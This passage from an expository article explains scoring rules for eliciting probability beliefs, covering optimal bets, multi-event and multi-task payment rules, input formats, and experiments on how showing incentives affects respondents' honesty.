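For a single event, the best rule is always a pair of bets that are worth the same to someone who knows only the prior. For example, if 80 per cent of days are dry, one bet pays $2.50 if it is dry and the other pays $10 if it rains. Both are worth $2 to someone who knows only this, and any news that changes the probability of rain makes one bet worth more than the other.

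The proof uses the curve G, which gives an honest respondent's expected payment at each belief. It keeps the curve's height at the prior and at beliefs of 0 and 100 per cent, and replaces the rest with two straight lines that form a V with its point at the prior. Because G is convex, it never rises above these lines, so the change never lowers an informed respondent's expected payment, and an uninformed respondent expects the same amount as before. The lines are no steeper than the curve at either end, so the payments stay within the cap.

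From such bets, the questioner learns only whether the respondent's belief is above or below the prior. According to the paper, mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule makes honesty strictly best again. With nine tenths of the $10 on the bet and one tenth on the quadratic rule, the charts are still worth $2.31 to the respondent, but misstating her belief by ten percentage points costs her 1 cent instead of 10 cents.

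The questioner also has to know the prior. If she doesn't, the quadratic rule is a reasonable choice, though it can reward effort poorly. When the best pair of bets would give a gain of a fraction c of the cap, the quadratic rule guarantees only c² of the cap. The example above is the worst case for c = ¼. For c = 1/20, the guarantee is 2.5 cents where the bets would give 50. A rule meant to work for every prior must spread its curvature over all beliefs, whereas the bets concentrate it at one. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* proves that no other rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32 times as much as the quadratic rule. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) considers a questioner who has only limited knowledge of what the respondent could learn, and finds that the quadratic rule has the largest worst-case gain in a large family of such cases.

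Risk aversion complicates the choice of bets. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, study respondents whose dislike of a given risk doesn't depend on their wealth. They ask which money payments make honest reporting about an event the best choice, however strong that dislike is. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, the only such rules that vary with the report pay a high amount if the outcome the respondent reported as likelier occurs, and a low amount if it doesn't. So the $10 bet on a 50–50 event is safe to use with anyone, but the bets for an 80 per cent event have to be adjusted for the respondent's risk aversion.

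A somewhat risk-averse respondent can be willing to pay more for information than a risk-neutral one, because better information also makes the bet less risky. If a 50 per cent chance of $10 is worth only $4.15 to her, she will pay up to $2.63 to see the charts, compared with $2.50 for a risk-neutral person. If she is extremely risk-averse, she will pay almost nothing.

### Several events and a single effort

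The respondent may learn about many events from a single effort. Dividing the cap among separate bets works badly when she can't tell in advance which event she will learn about. In the earlier example of a student grading a classmate's work on 20 criteria, reading the work was worth 25 cents when the cap was divided and $3.21 when the student could place a $10 bet on one criterion of their choice.

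*Optimization of Scoring Rules* proposes paying on one event only, the one where the respondent's own report gives her the highest expected score:

1. For each event, the questioner sets up two bets that someone who knows only the prior would value at half the cap.
2. The respondent reports a probability for every event.
3. The questioner works out from the report which bet the respondent should value most.
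4. She pays out on that bet alone.

The respondent has no reason to lie, because the rule selects the bet she would choose for herself. The questioner can also let her name one event and state its probability, which reduces the report to two numbers.

The rule pays more for surprising news. Suppose a town is dry on 80 per cent of days. A bet on dry weather pays $6.25 if it is dry and nothing if it rains, while a bet on rain pays $10 if it rains and $3.75 if it is dry. Without news, each bet has an expected value of $5. If a respondent comes to believe that the town has a 60 per cent chance of rain, the bet on rain is worth $7.50 to her. Suppose she also believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance in a city where it normally has a 50 per cent chance. Her best bet there is worth only $7, so the questioner pays her according to her bet on the town. A teacher who uses the rule for students' reviews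 of each other's work rewards them most for spotting rare mistakes.

The paper proves that this rule is the best possible if the informed beliefs are spread symmetrically around the prior. Otherwise it achieves at least an eighth of the best possible gain, even when the events are connected. The proof makes the beliefs symmetric by adding their mirror image, which at worst halves the gain. It then widens the range of outcomes to fit the mirror image, which at worst divides the gain by a further four. The questioner needs to know only the prior probability of each event. With a $10 cap, errors of up to two percentage points in these probabilities reduce the gain by at most 60 cents.

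Dividing the cap among k events gives at least 1/k of the gain from paying on the event with the highest expected score, and hence at least 1/(8k) of the best possible gain. Drawing one event at random for payment gives an equally weak incentive for effort. Paying on the event with the highest expected score takes no more work to check than a random draw, because both require only one outcome.

Dividing the cap does no harm when the effort teaches the respondent a little about every event. Suppose the events in three cities are independent, each with a 50 per cent chance, and the charts make her 70 per cent sure of her call in each. Her expected payment rises from $5 to $7 whether the $10 is divided among the three cities or paid on just one. If the questioner instead pays $10 only when at least two of the three calls are right, her expected payment rises to $7.84.

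This last bet beats the rule that pays on one event, even though the beliefs are symmetric. The optimality proof does not cover it, because the proof applies only to rules under which the separate probabilities are enough to make honesty best, and the value of a bet on two out of three also depends on how the events are connected. Liu and Saona describe the form of the best rule when the questioner can use the whole joint distribution. The questioner offers every bet that pays between 0 and M in each state and whose value under the prior is at most a fixed limit. The respondent does best to collect the full M in the states whose probability has risen by the largest factor, adding states until the bet's value under the prior reaches the limit. With three cities and a limit of $5, she can cover four of the eight combinations, and she picks those in which at least two of her calls are right.

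Asking only for separate probabilities can leave a respondent with no incentive to do valuable research. Suppose weather charts show whether cities A and B will have the same or opposite weather, but not which city will be wet. Her separate answers are 50 per cent whether or not she reads the charts, so no rule based on those answers rewards her for reading them. A $10 bet on "same weather" or "opposite weather" would make the charts worth $5 to her.

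### Effort on several tasks

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to a teacher whose student can work on some tasks and skip others. Each task has a yes-or-no answer, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Working on a task has a cost and reveals the answer with a certain probability. The teacher sees only the student's answers, and wants the student to work on the most valuable set of tasks for a limited total reward. For one task with cost c and success probability p, she needs to offer a prize of at least 2c/p, because a student who just guesses already wins half the time.

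Hartline and colleagues show that finding the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient general method would settle the P versus NP problem. They therefore study two simple rules.

A threshold rule pays the full prize if the student knows enough answers and gets none wrong. The payment halves for each answer she is short of the threshold. Guessing an answer would also halve her expected payment, so she may as well admit what she doesn't know. Suppose there are ten tasks, work always reveals the answer, and the teacher has $10. If the teacher offers $1 for each task separately, the student works only on tasks that cost her at most 50 cents. If the teacher instead offers $10 with a threshold of ten, she is willing to do all the tasks even at 99 cents each, because skipping one would halve her payment and guessing all ten answers would earn her about 1 cent on average.

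The other rule adds up the scores for the separate tasks, subtracts a constant, and cuts off the result at zero and at the cap. It suits a long list of tasks on which work often succeeds. Suppose there are 100 tasks and work reveals each answer one time in five. A student who guesses everything gets about 50 right, and one who works on everything gets about 60. Totals below 35 or above 75 are very rare. The teacher can therefore pay 25 cents for each right answer above 35, up to $10, instead of 10 cents for every right answer. This makes nearly every answer worth two and a half times as much. The cut-offs can give a student a reason to misreport, so Hartline and colleagues choose the constant and the separate scores so that honest reporting remains the best strategy.

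With a budget of $11, this second rule gets at least as much valuable work as a teacher could get with $1 if she could watch the students. With equal budgets, the better of the two rules achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible value. That guarantee is too weak for a teacher to predict how well either rule would work in her class, but it shows that the shortfall can't grow without limit as she adds tasks. A similar guarantee holds if the student decides task by task whether to continue, as long as she never stops when one more task would be worth the effort to her.

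## Putting the question to people

A scoring rule gives a respondent a reason to be honest only if she has some idea of how her report affects her payment. She learns this from a page of instructions and the screen where she enters her probabilities, and both the instructions and the screen can change what she reports.

### Showing the states and the total

For an election, the questioner can list the candidates. For a quantity such as next year's temperature, she can show either a row of bins, each with a slider or a box for a number, or a chart that the respondent shapes directly.

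Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, found large differences between such formats. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to reproduce distributions of various shapes, and measured their speed and accuracy. They compared typed numbers, sliders, an adjustable curve like the one on the forecasting website Metaculus, and their own Click-and-Drag format, which accepts distributions of any shape. Click-and-Drag was the fastest and most accurate. People also found it more intuitive and less frustrating, and fewer gave up. The researchers were testing their own design, but they had registered the prediction in advance. When people used Click-and-Drag to forecast temperatures in New York, their distributions had fewer isolated spikes, the errors that the joint rule penalizes most when bins are narrow.

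With typed numbers or sliders, the respondent usually has to make the total 100 herself, though the computer can do it for her. Suppose someone with beliefs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) types 55 for A and 35 for B. If the computer gives C the remaining 10, her report costs her 7.5 cents on average under the joint rule with a $10 cap. If she instead types 20 for C and the computer divides each number by the total, her report becomes (0.5, 0.318, 0.182) and costs her a third of a cent on average. Filling in the last state gives it the combined error of all the others. Dividing avoids this, but if the computer does it while she types, the numbers she has already entered keep changing. A running total that must reach 100 before she can submit avoids both problems but requires her to do some arithmetic.

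Formats that force the total to 100 per cent can still elicit different distributions. Hu and Simmons (2020), in *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?*, compared two such formats: sliders and the Distribution Builder, in which people stack markers above each interval. The later paper covers ten studies, and its title gives the main finding: *Different Methods Elicit Different Belief Distributions*.

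For the general public, a few short questions may work better than a chart. Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys*, tested five formats and found that a sequence of five questions proposed by the economist Charles Manski gave reliable results. *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* describes another short format for asking about inflation. Respondents state the lowest and highest rates they think possible, then set the mean and the variance with two sliders. This format takes four numbers however fine the scale, but it can't record a belief with two peaks inside the range.

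### What happens when people see the payments

Under binarized quadratic payment for a single event, someone who reports 80 per cent has a 96 per cent chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36 per cent chance if it doesn't. If she reports 70 per cent instead, the chances are 91 and 51 per cent. If she believes 80 per cent, the honest report gives her an overall chance of 84 per cent, and the lower report gives her 83 per cent. But on the screen she sees that the lower report loses her 5 percentage points if the event happens and gains her 15 if it doesn't, and she has to weight the two correctly to see that honesty is better.

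Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people manage this. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn with known chances, such as 8 in 10 for red. Students in Pittsburgh then used a slider to report the chance that the urn was red, and could win $8. An honest report was the number they had just read. Danz and colleagues told everyone that the most accurate report would give the best chance of winning, but varied what else each group of 59 or 60 students saw.

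| What students saw besides that statement | Wrong when the chance was 50% | Wrong when it was 20, 30, 70 or 80% | Wrong in the direction of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for any report they considered | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A short verbal description of the payment rule | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
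| Nothing more | 23.8% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

The last two columns are both based on all the reports for chances other than 50 per cent. Wrong reports in the first group were off by an average of 17 points. Only 15 per cent of that group were right in all ten rounds, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw nothing more.

Another group of 60 began without numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their error rate rose from 22 per cent in the first two rounds to 34 per cent in the last two. Some students explained that their strategy was to report 50 per cent, which secured a 75 per cent chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

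Binarized payment should remove the effect of risk aversion, and students' attitudes to risk did not predict their errors. The calculator removed about a quarter of the errors for chances other than 50 per cent, so part of the problem is that people fail to combine the two chances of winning. Some people may also like having a decent chance in either case. Danz and colleagues offered 162 other people a direct choice among eleven pairs of winning chances, without asking about beliefs. When one of the two chances had a 20 per cent probability of counting, 51 per cent of people chose a more even pair than the best one, and 20 per cent chose a less even pair.

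The pull towards the centre can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund on why men enter competitions more often than women. Students reported a whole distribution, giving their chances of finishing first, second, third and fourth in a group of four. Among the 74 who did not see the payment numbers, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among the 68 who did see them, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A researcher with only the second group would have concluded that confidence does not help explain why men compete more often.

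Other payment rules have the same problem. When people were paid in money under the ordinary quadratic rule, showing them the incentives raised the share of wrong reports from 25.6 to 39.2 per cent (60 people in each group). *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under the mechanism that compares the answer with a random number. The two groups spent the same time on the task, and Sun attributes the increase to misunderstanding. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives behind the most popular methods discourage honest answers.

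### Listening to pairs decide

A wrong report could be a deliberate gamble, a slip, or a sign that the respondent suspects a trick. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel tried to tell these apart by reading partners' chat messages. Students at Ohio State University answered eleven questions both alone and in pairs, and the partners had to agree on an answer by chat. Of 307 students, 122 used a list of choices, 122 used binarized quadratic payment, and 63 saw no details of the incentives. All 307 read that honesty was best. Another 60 students, who got no advice about what to report, used a binarized linear rule, under which anyone who believes an event is more than 50 per cent likely should report 100.

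Two of the questions had obvious answers: the chance of drawing a red ball from a jar in which 12 of the 20 balls were red, and the chance of heads in a coin toss. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Question | List of choices | Binarized quadratic | Details hidden | Binarized linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar (60%), alone | 91.7 | 96.6 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Jar (60%), in pairs | 94.8 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 |
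| Coin (50%), alone | 91.5 | 84.8 | 93.7 | 79.7 |
| Coin (50%), in pairs | 98.3 | 93.1 | 100 | 100 |

Two people independently coded the chats. Under binarized quadratic payment, 8 of the 61 pairs submitted at least one answer that differed from the belief they had stated, compared with 3 of 61 pairs using lists. On the easy questions, only one of 244 answers under the quadratic rule differed from the stated belief. Sixteen pairs played with the on-screen calculator, mostly on questions they found hard. One pair began at 90 per cent and moved to 100 because the calculator seemed to show a higher chance of winning. Healy and Kagel conclude that people who misreport are mostly confused rather than trying to manipulate the rule.

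The results for the linear rule make it harder to credit the incentives for accurate answers. That rule rewards a report of 100 per cent for the jar, yet every pair said 60. People may tell the truth simply because someone asked them a plain question, so accurate answers to easy questions don't show that a scoring rule is working. The subjects in Bessler's 1989 experiment did learn to exploit an improper rule, but they had many periods to learn.

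### Why the two experiments disagree

Healy and Kagel also ran an online version with about 100 people in each of five groups, and again found no clear advantage in hiding the incentives. They ask readers not to say that the Pittsburgh paper "doesn't replicate", because they changed several things at once. They recruited different people, had them type numbers instead of clicking on a slider, and used different pictures, instructions and calculators.

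The slider may explain why so many Pittsburgh students misreported a known chance of 50 per cent. Even with the incentives hidden, 24 per cent of reports at Pittsburgh were wrong, compared with 6 per cent at Ohio State. But all the Pittsburgh groups used the same slider, so it can't by itself explain why they differed from one another. Ignoring errors of up to five points doesn't remove the difference either.

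A more likely explanation is that reports in the Ohio State questions had little room to move towards the centre, because the easy probabilities were 50 and 60 per cent. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved 29 per cent of the way to the centre when the true chance was 20 or 80 per cent, and 15 per cent of the way when it was 30 or 70. Moving 15 per cent of the way from 60 to 50 would change a report by only 1.5 percentage points. Healy and Kagel's easy questions are therefore good evidence that people don't misreport wildly, but weak evidence about how they report beliefs of 80 per cent or more.

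Healy and Kagel also scaled the quadratic payment so that it cost the same on average as the list. Healy's lecture slides show how to do this with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the ordinary rule applies. If it lands tails, the respondent wins with a fixed chance equal to the questioner's best guess of her belief. With a best guess of 80 per cent, someone who reports 80 has an 88 per cent chance of winning if the event happens and 58 per cent if it doesn't, instead of 96 and 36 under the ordinary rule. This halves the gap between the two chances, so she has less to hedge against.

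No scoring rule removes the temptation entirely. Healy and Kagel point out that honesty is best at a belief p only if a small change in the report trades the two chances of winning at a ratio of p to 1 − p. If her belief is 80 per cent, then under any strictly proper rule with smoothly varying payments, she must gain about four points of winning chance in the unlikely case for each point she gives up in the likely one.

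The two teams' results support much the same screen design. Healy and Kagel advise explaining the payment only in the instructions, not on the screen where people answer, and telling people that truthful answers maximize their expected earnings. The Pittsburgh group given only a verbal description saw almost exactly that, and its overall error rate of 24.5 per cent was not significantly different from the 21.7 per cent of the group that saw nothing. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about relying on this, because the incentives are supposed to make people want to answer truthfully once they understand them. Few people seem to mind the missing details, though, as only one of the 60 students who weren't given them asked for them afterwards.

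Their verbal description avoids formulas. The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. If the event happens, the respondent wins if her report is above the smaller number. If it doesn't happen, she wins if her report is below the larger one. A questioner can describe the joint rule almost as briefly by turning the earlier two-draw payment into a lottery. The computer draws two states at random, using the respondent's reported probabilities. She wins if either state matches the outcome. If neither matches, she loses if the two states are the same, and a coin toss decides if they are different. This gives her exactly the same chance of winning as the binarized joint payment. The Pittsburgh group tested only the two-state version.

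### A payoff table for many states, and a test of understanding

Some researchers prefer to teach people the rule rather than hide it. A table can show the payments for every report when there are two states, but this is impractical with ten, because even answers limited to multiples of 5 per cent allow about ten million possible reports.

Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2010), in *Applying Quadratic Scoring Rule transparently in multiple choice settings*, solved this by giving each probability one row, with a reward if that state occurs and a deduction if another does. Halving their amounts to fit a $10 cap gives a table like this:

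| Probability given to a state | Reward if it occurs | Deduction if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| 50% | $8.75 | $1.25 |
| 30% | $7.55 | $0.45 |
| 20% | $6.80 | $0.20 |
| 0% | $5.00 | $0 |

If the respondent reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and A wins, she looks up $8.75 for A and subtracts 45 cents for B and 20 cents for C. That leaves $8.10, the same amount the full formula gives. The table works for any number of states as long as the reported probabilities add up to 100 percent.

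Artinger and colleagues used it with 120 people who predicted how others would divide money, with ten possible answers to each question. Before the paid task, everyone had up to four attempts at each of three practice questions. These covered, in order, the reward for one correct prediction, the total deductions and the final payment. On the first attempt, 17 per cent got the first question wrong, 25 per cent got the third wrong, and only 52 per cent got all three right, though 96 per cent eventually solved the third. Without practice, many respondents are therefore likely to misread such a table.

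Working out a payment is easier than working out which report is best, so passing a practice test on payments doesn't show that someone can choose the best report. In Pittsburgh, 80 per cent of the students who saw the numbers said they understood how their pay was calculated, compared with 72 per cent of those who didn't. But only 70 per cent of the students who saw the numbers said they had always given their most accurate guess, compared with 85 per cent of the others. A better test would ask people to choose the best report for a stated belief. Students could have learned to do this with the Pittsburgh calculator, but it mainly helped those who scored well on a test of reflective thinking.

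### Menus of choices

Holt considers menus of choices between a bet and a lottery easy to understand and would use them instead of the quadratic rule. Holt dismisses binarized payment and later corrections as "band-aid fixes."

The experimental case for menus is less clear than the theoretical one. Healy and Kagel list nine earlier comparisons of methods, in which neither menus nor binarized quadratic payment ever came out worse, but none compared the two directly. In their own experiment, the two did about equally well on easy probabilities. Pairs using menus made more mistakes than the other pairs on questions about medians. On a question about a mean, they made fewer mistakes than pairs under the quadratic rule but more than pairs who saw no details. Healy and Kagel recommend menus because menus require a weaker assumption about how people treat chance.

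Lists also have half the incentive of separate quadratic scores, but a new design by Healy and Leo makes up the difference. It offers three options in each row:

- the prize if A wins
- the prize if A loses
- the prize with the percentage chance given by the row number

The rows run only from 50 to 100. Someone who believes A has a 70 per cent chance bets on A up to row 70 and takes the lottery after that. Someone who believes 30 per cent bets against A up to row 70. With half as many rows, the questioner is twice as likely to draw one where a given mistake matters. The expected loss from misreporting therefore rises to that of the separate quadratic score, and an honest respondent's average payment also matches that score's. With several candidates, the separate questions still cost more than the joint one, but without the extra cost that ordinary lists add. Healy and Kagel give no experimental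 results for the design.

### Asking for values instead of probabilities

If the states are values of a quantity, the questioner can ask for predictions instead of probabilities. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, ask for several predictions of the same number and penalize high and low errors differently. The best prediction, like the newsboy's best order, is a quantile. If a respondent loses *a* dollars for every unit her prediction is too low and *b* dollars for every unit it is too high, she should name the quantile at *a*/(*a* + *b*). If she loses three times as much for guessing too low, that is the value she thinks has a 75 per cent chance of being high enough. Five predictions with different penalties give five points on her distribution. People reason this way when they estimate how many days a job will take and add a margin because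 finishing late would cause problems.

In a laboratory experiment with five quantities, Eyting and Schmidt compared these predictions with a joint question about bins. They used binarized payment for both, with the quadratic rule for the bins. People made the predictions faster and liked them better. The bin distributions were too narrow, a sign of overconfidence, while those from the predictions were not. For some quantities, however, the predictions were more often too high or too low overall.

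Bins were more accurate when people had little information, and predictions were more accurate when people had different information from one another. Eyting and Schmidt suggest that people who know little use the boundaries of the bins as clues. The published version, Eyting and Schmidt (2021), adds experimental evidence that bins influence reports in this way. Bins can also fail to capture a belief. If the top bin for next year's change in earnings is "more than 12 per cent", someone who is sure of a larger rise puts all her probability there, and the questioner can't tell whether she expects 15 per cent or 40. With predictions she can give her own figures, but the questioner learns little about very unlikely values without asking about them.

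These experiments compare input formats, payment rules or kinds of question, but none compares a joint quadratic question with separate questions about the same states at the same budget. Such a test would be simple to run with a jar of balls in ten known colours. In theory the joint rule's incentive would be five times as strong, but with a $10 cap, moving five percentage points from one colour to another would cost 2.5 cents under the joint rule and half a cent under separate scores. People might well ignore both amounts, and differences in how the two formats lead them to think could then matter more than the difference in incentive.

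### Paying nothing for accuracy

The questioner can also pay everyone the same amount regardless of their answers. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paying for accuracy improved reports, and Healy and Kagel describe answers given without that incentive as noisier and more often at a default such as 50 per cent. But among the comparisons they list, one found the quadratic rule no better than no incentive, while another, by Armantier and Treich, found it better.

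Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared unpaid answers with two payment methods, binarized quadratic payment and a random-number mechanism, using probabilities that participants could work out from the information given. Neither payment method improved accuracy on average, and both took people longer and seemed harder to them. Binarized quadratic payment led to systematically larger errors than unpaid answers, regardless of people's skill with probabilities. The random-number mechanism also led to larger errors, but less systematically, and people who were good with numbers made fewer of them.

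Researchers can measure honesty exactly only on questions with a known answer, but such questions may make payment look less useful than it is. If the right number is on the screen, effort can't improve on it and an unfamiliar payment rule can only distract. Payment can help more when the respondent must study or calculate. The evidence is mixed on whether people need to see the incentives in such tasks. When Healy and Kagel's pairs had to update a probability after one piece of evidence, 73 per cent got it wrong with the details hidden, compared with 54 per cent using lists and 60 per cent under the quadratic rule. In Pittsburgh, when students had to update their beliefs, 33 per cent of the reports from those who saw the payments were more than 15 points from the right answer, against 25 to 28 per cent in most of the other groups.

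A flat fee doesn't depend on scores, so it also removes the extra payment that separate questions need to match the joint rule's incentive. The fee pays only for the respondent's time.
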